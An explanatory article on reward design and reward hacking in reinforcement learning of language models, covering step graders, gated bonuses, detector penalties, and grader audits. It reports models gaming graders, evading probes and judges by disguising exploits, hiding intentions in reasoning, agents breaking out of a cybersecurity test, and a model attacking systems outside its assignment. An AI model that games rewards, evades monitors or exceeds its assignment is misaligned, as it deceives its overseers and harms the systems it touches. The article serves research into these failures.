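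When a grader ranks answers, it scores solutions from a fixed model, and these may closely resemble its training data. When it provides rewards for training, the policy keeps changing. Pan and colleagues explain that the grader must then score text that is less and less like its training data, and that even slight rewording can change a score considerably.

The labels can also affect how much freedom the policy has. Liu and colleagues describe two kinds: a *correctness* label records whether a step is right by itself, and a *value* label estimates how likely the step is to lead to a right answer. A developer can get a value label by having a model finish the solution from that step several times. If seven of ten continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 0.7.

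For the invoice memo, a correctness label depends on what the labeler considers a proper step, and a labeler who expects the agent to read the files one by one may mark down the script that puts them all in a table. A value label would give the script credit if it tends to lead to accepted memos. But value labels are noisy, because a continuation can recover from a mistake and make it look harmless. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, cites a finding that such labels are often worse than human ones. Value labels also repeat the outcome grader's mistakes, because they forecast its score.

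DeepSeek's researchers tried step graders while developing R1 and abandoned them for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define. Checking whether a step was correct was also hard, because labels from models were unsatisfactory and labels from people didn't scale. They also wrote that a learned step grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. They still considered step graders useful for ranking answers. They gave no figures, so this is a report of experience rather than an experiment, but it fits the pattern in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Steps are probably even harder to define in office work, because a written proof is divided into lines, while building a table of twenty invoices could count as one step or twenty.

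### Adding up step scores

Some of the hacking comes from how training combines the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds them up, so a solution can earn a higher total by including a bad step. For example, if a step grader gives two sound steps 0.9 each, the total is 1.8. Adding a bad step that scores 0.1 raises it to 1.9.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes defining the value of a step as the lowest score from that step onwards, instead of the sum of the scores. When ranking answers, Lightman and colleagues had avoided the problem by multiplying the step scores, which they treated as probabilities. The table compares the three rules.

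| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sound steps | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Two sound steps and a bad one | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Two sound steps and eight restatements | 0.9 ten times | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| A sound step and an unusual one that the grader underrates | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Multiplying them penalizes length even when all the steps are sound. Taking the minimum does neither, and one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

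Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues identified summing step rewards as a primary cause of hacking with step graders, and found that taking the minimum instead substantially reduced it. Cheng and colleagues themselves report that training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, the policy reached about the same accuracy as one trained on an answer key, in 30% as many training steps. Adding 10% answer-key rewards reduced hacking further and gave their best model.

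However, using the minimum makes some of the grader's mistakes matter more. In the last row of the table, a single low score for an unusual step decides the result. If a step grader for the invoice memo underrates the script, every memo that uses it scores lower, however good the other steps are. A policy can also avoid a low minimum by writing fewer steps, since each step is another chance of a low score. The rule therefore works best when the grader rarely marks down a good step, which is more likely in mathematics than in work where the acceptable methods vary.

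### Paying for steps only when the result is right

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested a gated reward on a model that judges answers. The model receives a question and two long answers, and it can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before deciding which is better. The researchers made more than 27,000 training pairs by having a model answer each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and treating the answer written with the document as the better one.

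They trained the judge with GRPO in groups of five rollouts. A correct verdict earned 1, and choosing the right search tool earned up to 0.5 more, but only if the verdict was correct. They then compared this reward with two variants:

| Reward | What the judge learned to do |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | Search too little and guess from what it already knew, with noticeably lower accuracy |
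| Correct verdict, plus a tool bonus in every case | Search too much, in both training and testing |
| Correct verdict, plus a tool bonus only if the verdict is correct | Search when useful, with the best balance of the three |

The judge searches too little because it can guess between the two answers and be right half the time. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that it did any research.

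GRPO helps explain the excessive searching. Suppose all five verdicts are wrong, but two rollouts used the right tool and got 0.5 for it. Their advantages are +1.22, and the other three get −0.82. Training then reinforces searching on questions where searching didn't help. With the gate, all five rollouts score zero and the group has no effect.

The size of the bonus mattered less. When Hu, Shi and colleagues doubled its weight, average accuracy was 89.6% compared with 86.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their main results give 91.3% for the model, so accuracy seems to vary by a few points between runs or tests. They show the two failures mainly through training curves and descriptions, which support the direction of the effects better than their size.

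A gate prevents the policy from earning step rewards when the result is bad, but the reward can still over-prescribe the steps. Suppose all five rollouts reach correct verdicts. The four that used the approved tool score 1.5 each, and the fifth, which needed no search, scores 1.0. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the fifth rollout gets an advantage of −2. Training then strongly discourages a correct verdict because the judge reached it without the tool.

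DIVER, the method from Hu, Zhang and colleagues' diversity experiments in mathematics, also uses a gate, but its bonus is for unusual solutions. Its formula bonus is based on the share of a solution's formulas that appear in no other solution in the group. If two of a solution's five formulas are unique, that share is 0.4. The researchers capped the bonus and reduced it during training so that the policy would explore early and concentrate on accuracy later.

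As with the tool bonus, a policy can earn a diversity bonus on a hard problem more easily than it can find the right answer. Giving the bonus only for wrong answers therefore led to the same long solutions and poor accuracy as giving it for all answers.

Both experiments had a reliable gate because the researchers knew the correct verdict or answer. A designer who gates the bonus for reading invoices would have to rely on a model judge to decide whether to accept the memo. If the judge accepts an invented waiting-time charge, the agent also gets the bonus.

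### A hundred expert judgements

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) studied what a designer can do with little expert time. They trained only one intermediate step of a question-answering system, a small model that rewrites the user's question as a search query. A search engine then finds documents, and another model writes the answer. "Dense" here means that a single rewrite gets a graded score instead of a hit or a miss, though the term usually describes rewards given at many steps.

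The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, asked experts to grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps the important names and other specifics | 0.25 |
| Adds terms that narrow the search | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 |

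A model judge scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers checked its scores against the experts' grades before training. The reward combined this rubric score with a graded search score, which depended on how many of the top documents contained the known answer and how high those documents ranked. The rubric score made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward.

They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 79,000 general-knowledge questions and tested it on 9,000 others. The last row of the table shows the version that gives the rubric a 15% share.

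| Method | Groups with differing scores | Answer in top 3 documents | Answer in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Prompted rewriting, no training | – | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Trained on hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained on graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Trained on graded search score and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

Compared with using the original question unchanged, the best reward improved the top-three result by 2.1 points and the top-ten result by 0.6. Bansal and colleagues emphasize the 6-point gain over training with a hit-or-miss reward, but that training did no better than a prompt, and both did worse than the original question.

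The second column gives the researchers' explanation for the weak hit-or-miss result. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rewrite gets the same score, and this happened in 93.5% of the hit-or-miss groups. They argue that a graded reward helps because it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Yet they report that all eight rewrites missed in only 18.3% of groups. If the two figures describe the same conditions, all eight rewrites were hits in about three quarters of the groups. In that case, the graded reward helped mainly by separating good queries from adequate ones.

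Having more groups with differing scores wasn't enough either. The graded search score alone raised the share of such groups from 6.5% to 41.4%, but only matched the original question on the top-three measure. Adding the rubric raised the share by just 3 more points, but accounted for all of the improvement over the original question. This suggests that what the reward measures matters at least as much as how finely it is graded.

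Two model judges not used in training also gave higher ratings to answers based on the rubric-trained queries. With three documents per question, the average rating rose from 0.743 with the graded search score alone to about 0.755 with the rubric added. The gain is small, but it is harder to attribute to gaming than a rise in the rubric score would be. The questions have known answers, which the search score uses, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on tasks without an answer key.

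Part of the reward is also probably over-prescriptive. The program multiplies the search score by a factor that depends on how many of the question's words and names the rewrite keeps. A rewrite that keeps none of them receives only 40% of its search score, even if the search ranks the answer first. But one of the main reasons to rewrite a question is that the user's words differ from those in the documents. A customer might ask about "taking money out early" when the relevant page refers only to "premature distributions", and this factor penalizes replacing the first phrase with the second.

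### Shortcuts and loopholes

Two surveys from 2026 draw opposite lessons about step rewards. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer, regardless of how the model reached it, encourages the model to guess, invent its reasoning or misuse tools. Yang, Jiang and colleagues argue that each component a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and that outcome rewards are harder to hack because they have fewer components. However, they also warn that outcome rewards can produce models that are right for the wrong reasons.

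Two experiments support the complaint about outcome rewards. Uesato and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning when their steps weren't supervised, and the OpenReward judge stopped searching when it was rewarded only for its verdict. The problem is more serious when a policy can easily get the outcome right by luck. A judge choosing between two options can guess, but an agent is unlikely to guess which two of twenty invoices bill for the same delivery.

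The warning about added components has more evidence behind it. The hungry agent stayed at the water, the ungated tool bonus led to pointless searches, the ungated diversity bonus led to very long solutions, and summed step scores made training collapse. In each case the agent could collect the extra reward without achieving the result.

But an extra component doesn't always cause this failure. The rubric score in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had no gate, so a tidy query that found nothing could still earn up to 45% of the maximum reward. Search results improved anyway, and were almost the same whether the rubric's share was 15% or 45%. One plausible reason is that a query that keeps the right names and adds specific terms usually also finds better documents. It is hard to score well on this rubric without helping the search, whereas a policy can easily run a pointless search or write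 an extra page of mathematics. To judge a reward's safety, it is therefore more useful to ask how a policy could earn each component while doing the task badly than to count the components.

Whether outcome rewards are harder to hack also depends on the outcome grader. Most of the training experiments in this dispute used an answer key or a label known to be correct. When a model judge scores a finished answer against a rubric, the policy can exploit the judge even without step rewards, as the medical models did by filling their answers with extra claims and disclaimers. For a memo, leaving out step rewards removes some loopholes but keeps those in the judge.

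Rewarding a model's written reasoning carries another risk. According to research that Yang, Jiang and colleagues summarize, strong penalties for undesirable reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text.

### Whether step rewards narrow the methods

A step reward can raise accuracy while teaching the policy to solve every task the same way. Of these experiments, only Hu, Zhang and colleagues' work on DIVER measured variety directly, by tracking how much the solutions in a group differed in wording and formulas. Both measures stayed high with DIVER but declined with two other training methods, one that limited the loss of randomness in word choice and one that rewarded success across several attempts.

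This isn't strong evidence by itself, because DIVER rewards those differences, and a policy can vary its wording without finding another method. Pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, is a better measure because the reward didn't include it and it rises if different attempts succeed on different problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, DIVER solved 50.0% of the problems in at least one of 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than the method that preserved randomness. With 1,024 attempts on the 2024 competition, it reached 86.7%, also 6.7 points ahead of the best competing method. Each competition set has only 30 problems, so both leads amount to two problems, but the advantage appeared on nearly all the tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

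The other studies don't report whether their rewards left several good approaches open. Uesato and colleagues counted reasoning errors, and Lightman and colleagues counted correct choices. Booth and colleagues checked whether the best policy under a reward performed as well as it should. Hu, Shi and colleagues observed how much their judge searched. Bansal and colleagues measured how often scores differed within a group, but two rewrites can get different scores even if they use the same approach.

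The experiments therefore provide much better evidence about hacking than about over-prescription. For the invoice memo, a designer could collect accepted memos from before and after training and sort them by method, such as reading the files in order, building one table or writing a script. If nearly all the later memos used one method, it might be the best method or only the one that the step reward rewarded. Training a second policy without the step reward would help the designer tell which.

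## Experiments on deterring reward hacking

### How large a penalty has to be

Designers rarely find every loophole before training starts, so they may also try to detect cheating and penalize it. The size of the penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often the detector catches it.

Suppose an accepted memo earns 1, a memo that honestly admits failure earns 0, and a memo caught cheating earns −c. The detector catches a cheat with probability p, and the grader accepts every cheat that the detector misses. The average reward for cheating is then

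(1 − p) − p × c

A policy that would otherwise fail gains by cheating unless the penalty c is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the probability that the detector catches a cheat. The penalty must exceed about 0.11 if the detector catches 90% of cheats, and 9 if it catches 10%.

A large penalty would do no harm if the detector never flagged honest work. But if it flags a share f of honest memos, the average reward for an honest success is

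(1 − f) − f × c = 1 − f(1 + c)

The table shows the result when the detector flags 5% of honest successes.

| Cheats caught | Penalty needed | Average reward for an honest success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.50 |

With the weakest detector, the penalty halves the expected reward for good work. If the detector also flags 5% of the memos that admit failure, the penalty must be larger, because honest memos are then sometimes penalized too. It must exceed (1 − p) ÷ (p − f), which is 18 for the weakest detector, and at that penalty the expected reward for an honest success is only 0.05. If a detector flags honest work as often as cheating, no penalty can deter cheating.

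False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across honest work. A detector built from ordinary memos might mistake a script that extracts all twenty invoices for an attempt to avoid reading them. Suppose it flags 3% of ordinary memos and 40% of memos written with the script. With a penalty of 9, a good ordinary memo earns 0.7 on average and a good memo written with the script earns −3, so the agent would do better to give up than to use the better method. With a penalty of 0.11, a good memo written with the script still earns 0.56 on average. Using a heavy penalty to make up for a poor detector can therefore over-prescribe the steps as strongly as any step reward.

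### When admitting failure earns nothing extra

Some graders give caught cheating the same score as honest failure, which makes c zero. For example, in a group of 16 rollouts on a task too hard for the policy, 13 might admit failure and three might cheat, and the detector might catch two of those three.

| Rollouts | Score without penalty | Advantage | Score with penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
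| 13 that admit failure | 0 | −0.26 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 2 caught cheating | 0 | −0.26 | −1 | −2.19 |
| 1 that cheats undetected | 1 | +3.87 | 1 | +2.48 |

Without the penalty, the advantages of the three cheating rollouts add up to about +3.4, so training encourages cheating even though the detector caught most of it. With the penalty, they add up to about −1.9, and admitting failure gets a small positive advantage.

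OpenAI reportedly scored a cybersecurity test without such a penalty in July 2026, when its agents broke out of the test environment. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, who also worked on the study of the hungry agent, analyzed the scoring with two co-authors, according to the Romanian outlet Financiarul, which relayed an October article in *Fortune*. An agent that couldn't answer got the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this is probably one reason the agents behaved as they did.

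The explanation fits the arithmetic, but it also assumes that the scoring influenced the agents. A test score doesn't change a model unless the developer trains on it, so the scoring could have influenced the agents only if they had learned from similar scoring in earlier training, or if they knew or guessed how the test worked. OpenAI may also have been unable to detect the cheating through the score. The newsletter EHO Musings quotes a passage, apparently from OpenAI, saying that the internal grader didn't check whether an agent had used the proper solution. If so, the chance of detection, p, was zero, and no penalty would have been large enough to deter cheating.

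OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. A designer could make giving up more attractive by adding a small reward, a, for admitting failure. If p is the chance of catching a cheat, the penalty then only has to exceed (1 − p − a) ÷ p. With a detector that catches half of all cheats, setting a to 0.2 lowers the penalty needed from 1 to 0.6. But a policy that expects to solve fewer than 20% of its tasks would then get more reward by giving up at once. Shopify's assistant similarly learned to explain why it couldn't help.

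### Training against a detector

The formulas treat p as fixed, but training can change it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built three environments, each with a known loophole:

| Task | Reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
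| Medical questions where the patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for otherwise agreeing with the patient | Agree with the patient |
| One-paragraph biographies | Points for the number of facts, the share that are true, and overall quality | Add many facts, true or not |

They trained with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per task, and ran every experiment ten times, each with the training data in a different order. In the coding environment, they counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if the policy's accuracy fell below half its starting level. Without a detector, all ten coding runs counted as hacked.

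The researchers tried two detectors. One was a model judge, Qwen3 235B, which read each answer and rated how likely it was to be a hack. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes text. They trained the probe on related data that didn't include this exploit. They set both detectors' thresholds to flag about 5% of honest answers, then penalized flagged answers.

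The policy still hacked the reward in most runs. After training with the judge, it solved slightly more problems than at the start, but far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole. After training with the probe, it solved slightly fewer than at the start.

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these simulated detectors suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, and the policies solved at least as many problems. Unlike a real detector's mistakes, random mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn. A real judge might catch 90% of exploits overall but only 20% of those that come with a confident explanation, so the policy can learn to add one.

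With the simulated 90% detector, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward for hacking at 0.8 and for an honest attempt at about 1.25. The first figure is the 0.5 for code that compiles plus a 10% chance of keeping the 3.0. The second matches a policy that solves 35% of the problems and loses 3.0 on the 10% of honest attempts that the detector flags:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Under the same assumptions, the two rewards are equal when the policy solves 20% of the problems. Its average solve rate was about that at the start of training, so hacking would still have earned more reward on the harder problems, even with a detector that is right nine times out of ten.

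### How the policy gets past it

When trained against the probe, the policy first learned forms of the exploit that the probe had never recognized well. Once hacking was common, the policy's internal activity also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The second change is more worrying because it could also mislead other tools for examining a model's internal workings. It occurred even though the probe affected training only through the reward.

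In runs with the judge, the policy presented its exploits as ordinary code. In these runs, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each in runs without the judge. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often, but the correlations were tiny (about −0.03), so no single trick explains much of the judge's failure.

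Tests before training didn't show which judge would stay accurate as the policy changed. Four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Policies trained against the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

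In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, even though the policy had never trained against them. Keeping a reference judge out of training therefore offers only partial protection. A different kind of check, such as looking up each charge in the invoices, is less likely to fail in the same way.

### Penalizing flagged work or leaving it out

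A designer can also discard flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them, which Wong and colleagues call *screening*. This keeps detected hacks out of the update but doesn't discourage them. Screening with the probe completely prevented the internal shift, because the policy got no reward for lowering the probe's score by small amounts. Some runs still hacked using exploits the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

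Screening may not be fully effective even with a perfect detector. In early runs of the coding experiment, with only three per setting, the researchers screened out every successful hack, but the hacking rate still rose to 0.9%. Some correct answers also contained an attempt at the exploit, and these still earned a reward.

Stronger penalties worked better against hacking but created more pressure to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging, and whether the penalty rose with the detector's score. Weak or rare penalties didn't stop hacking at all, and the policy kept hacking despite the occasional penalty without needing to evade the detector. At the other extreme, the penalty rose with the detector's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of these runs, the policy ended up writing only wrong answers as it learned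 to lower that score, because the penalty had become a larger part of the reward than the task.

A probe trained on examples from the same exploit did much better. The researchers collected hacks from three runs without a detector, trained a probe on them, and repeated the runs with the probe. The policy didn't hack in any of the three, and its internal activity didn't shift. With the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the shift returned and was at least as large as with the original probe. So a detector can appear to work while the policy is already learning to evade it.

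Finally, they applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks by flagging more answers, replacing some hard tasks with easier ones, and using either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. This table compares hacking rates with those of runs that had no detector:

| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 22.4 points lower | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies | 9 points lower | 86.2 points lower |

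On the medical questions, both detectors reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. The biography probe mostly failed. It caught 68% of invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claims that better detectors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper claims only that some of them returned hacking to its level before training.

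The biography task is the closest of the three to the invoice memo, because both give the policy an incentive to invent things that sound informative. The results suggest that a designer should use a capable judge and flag generously. But this causes more false alarms, and the researchers measured the biographies' overall score, not whether unusual but honest ones lost marks.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

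A policy has less to gain from cheating on tasks it can solve. To test this, Wong and colleagues replaced some of the problems in the coding task with easier ones. At the start of training, the policy solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy one. Without a detector, all the runs on the hard set hacked, but only 60% of those on the easy set did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the hacking.

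Tasks can also be too easy. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company planted a hack in short writing tasks and trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for 100 steps. The prompt listed rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward was

reward = (1 − w) × score on the rules + w × hidden score

The hidden score was 1 if the answer contained the word "silver" and 0 otherwise, and w was its weight. The prompt never mentioned this word. Prime Intellect then changed only how the rules were scored:

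| Scoring of the rules | Score on the rules | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer must satisfy every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The pattern follows from how GRPO compares answers within a group. When all the answers get the same score on the rules, they differ only in whether they contain "silver", so the hidden score determines all the advantages. When they differ in how well they follow the rules, the rules score also affects the advantages and can outweigh the hidden score. The coding results are consistent with this, because the policy starts at 49% on the easy set, which is easy only in comparison with the hard set. In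 both experiments, the policy hacked less when it had a realistic chance of improving its score without hacking.

A designer could therefore choose tasks by how often the policy solves them, but only if the success rate excludes hacks. *DAPO*'s filter discards tasks that every rollout passes or every rollout fails, but it wouldn't screen out undetected hacks. If fifteen rollouts fail honestly and one passes by cheating, the results are mixed, so the filter keeps the task.

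### When an extra rule backfires

Prime Intellect next banned words containing the letter "v", a rule that the hack would break, but hacking increased. So many common words contain a "v" that the policy had trouble improving its score on the rules, and using the hidden word, "silver", became the easier way to raise its reward. An answer that had already broken the rule by using "never" lost nothing more by adding "silver".

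Similarly, if a designer required the memo to cite a contract clause for every dispute and the agent could rarely find the right one, it might get the most reward by inventing a clause.

Instructions in the prompt also had unexpected effects. This table shows how many steps passed before hacking took off, for the 1B model and a larger version with 3 billion parameters:

| Added instruction | 1B model | 3B model |
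|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Don't write about metals or metallic colors | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimize for any scoring patterns | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

Prime Intellect's table is a good reason to test a warning before relying on it, but it doesn't show that warnings generally fail. Prime Intellect concludes that telling a model not to hack can have the opposite effect, but the instruction it tested forbade a topic and didn't mention cheating. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely, especially in small models that handle "do not" poorly. Prime Intellect also gives only one figure per condition, and Wong and colleagues found that hacking can start much earlier in one run than in another. The permission even had opposite effects in the two models.

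### How rare a trick can be

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect asked for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word each time:

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

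"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. The lowest percentages match three, two and one appearances in 640 stories, so the true starting rates are uncertain. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but does not make it safe. This is reasonable for a hack that appears occasionally, since at 0.16%, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in the run's 12,800 rollouts even if its frequency had never risen. The runs provide little evidence about exploits that need several unlikely actions in a row, which a policy may never try.

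The runs also suggest that a sudden change in vocabulary is a useful warning sign of a hack that nobody anticipated. As "Tuesday" spread, nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, because the policy had started to write a different kind of story. A hack that suits the task may not produce this sign. "Copper" spread with almost no such side effects, since a copper key fits easily into a forest tale.

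### When the hacking fails to appear

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that EleutherAI had trouble getting models to reward hack. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that weak tests missed.

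These models are larger relatives of the one that hacked in every unmonitored run on Wong and colleagues' hard problems. The number of exploits may account for much of the difference. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, one exploit worked on every problem, so each success made the next more likely. With 26 kinds of exploit, one that worked on one problem usually earned no reward on another.

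EleutherAI then trained four models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Because models with similar ability to hack can differ in how often they do so unprompted, a designer can't assume that an environment is safe just because one model trained in it without hacking.

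IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports the opposite result. In all four of its scenarios, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning consistently learned to exploit the weakness without being told to cheat. In one scenario, they could alter the field that held their own score, a far more direct route to a high reward than most of EleutherAI's exploits.

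### What rewarded cheating teaches

A faulty grader that rewards a policy for inventing charges in invoice memos might only make those memos worse, or it might also make the policy more willing to break rules in other tasks. EleutherAI saw a mild form of the second effect when training GPT-OSS on some exploits led it to use others.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about exploits, then trained it in coding environments where those exploits worked. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that its training had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. Penalizing hacks limited this wider misbehavior when the researchers could identify the hacks correctly.

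They also tested *inoculation prompting*, which leaves the exploit in place. The developer tells the model during training that using the exploit is acceptable, then removes this permission before deploying the model. The model still hacked during training, but its wider misbehavior decreased, probably because it learned to follow an unusual instruction rather than to break a rule for reward. For the invoice task, the developer might tell the model that the exercise tests the grader and that any memo the grader accepts will do.

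Inoculation leaves the flawed reward in place, so the agent still practises inventing charges during training and may continue once the permission is gone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper on Qwen3-4B, compared inoculation with methods that act on detected hacks, in coding and medical conversations. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and didn't significantly increase hacking. But in early coding runs with the same model, inoculation gave only partial protection. Some policies hardly hacked after the permission was removed, while others hacked almost all the time. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance most.

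Anthropic has since tested another model on tasks with known loopholes, according to Financiarul's summary of the *Fortune* article. After training had repeatedly rewarded the shortcuts, the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This second-hand account supports the direction of the 2025 finding, but it includes no rates that could confirm the size of the effect.

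These results don't show what the model has learned. It may have picked up a habit of taking shortcuts, or it may now work out what a grader will reward and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, addresses this problem, starting from the fact that a model can produce the right output for the wrong reason. In a well-known example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

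Their approach is to give a model contrasting beliefs to separate motives that normally lead to the same behavior. For the memo, a researcher might train one copy of the agent to believe that graders prefer long memos and another to believe that they prefer short ones, then ask both for two pages. If each copy wrote to the length it thought graders preferred, the expected grade would be driving its behavior rather than the director's request.

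The distinction affects how well penalties work. A penalty can weaken a habit of cheating if the detector catches it often enough. A policy that aims for reward may instead learn when the detector is likely to catch cheating, and cheat only in other situations. Either outcome could produce a low rate of detected cheating.

### From small models to large training runs

The penalty formulas hold for a model of any size, but their inputs don't carry over from one size to another. A larger policy solves more tasks honestly, which reduces the incentive to cheat, but it may also find more exploits and hide them better. Large runs also give rare exploits more chances to appear.

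Detection was also unusually easy to study in these small experiments, because Wong and colleagues knew the exploit in each environment and could label hacks independently of the detector. Financiarul reports that companies now run tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises at once and rely largely on other models to monitor them. Nobody has a complete list of the exploits in those exercises, so nobody can calculate p for the ones that matter most.

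Blocking an exploit doesn't always stop agents from pursuing it either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and agents then tried to get around the block with other commands. Closing the loophole is still the better choice when possible, because a closed loophole yields no reward and produces no false alarms. Wong and colleagues likewise write that detectors can't replace careful design of the environment.

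The qualitative findings are more likely to transfer than the rates. Policies exploit consistent errors in a detector, and they hack more when honest work has little chance of success. Both effects follow from how reinforcement learning works, and neither depends on the size of the model. A designer of the invoice task could estimate p and f before training by inserting false charges into some good memos and running the detector on both versions. The honest set should include memos written by unusual methods. The designer would also need to repeat the test during training with the policy's latest memos, because a detector that passed at the start may no longer work.

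## Audits of graders that accept wrong work or reject right work

### Two error rates

A grader can accept wrong work or reject right work, just as a cheating detector can miss cheats or flag honest work. To audit a grader, somebody runs it on work of known quality and counts both kinds of mistake.

| | Grader accepts it | Grader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | Correct verdict | False rejection, which discourages a valid solution |
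| Bad work | False acceptance, which rewards hacking | Correct verdict |

false acceptance rate = bad work accepted ÷ all bad work

false rejection rate = good work rejected ÷ all good work

Suppose an auditor has 100 good invoice memos and 100 bad ones, and the grader accepts 90 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. Its false acceptance rate is 20% and its false rejection rate is 10%. The auditor needs both numbers, because a grader that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero. It also matters whether the false rejections fall mostly on memos that use one method.

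The damage from false acceptances also depends on how often the policy does good work. Early in training, perhaps only 10 of 200 memos are good. The same grader would accept 9 of those and 38 of the 190 bad ones, so about 80% of accepted memos would be bad. Once 150 of the 200 are good, it would accept 135 good memos and 10 bad ones, and the share of accepted memos that are bad would fall to 7%.

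Most detailed audits concern code, because an auditor can often check a verdict by running the program.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

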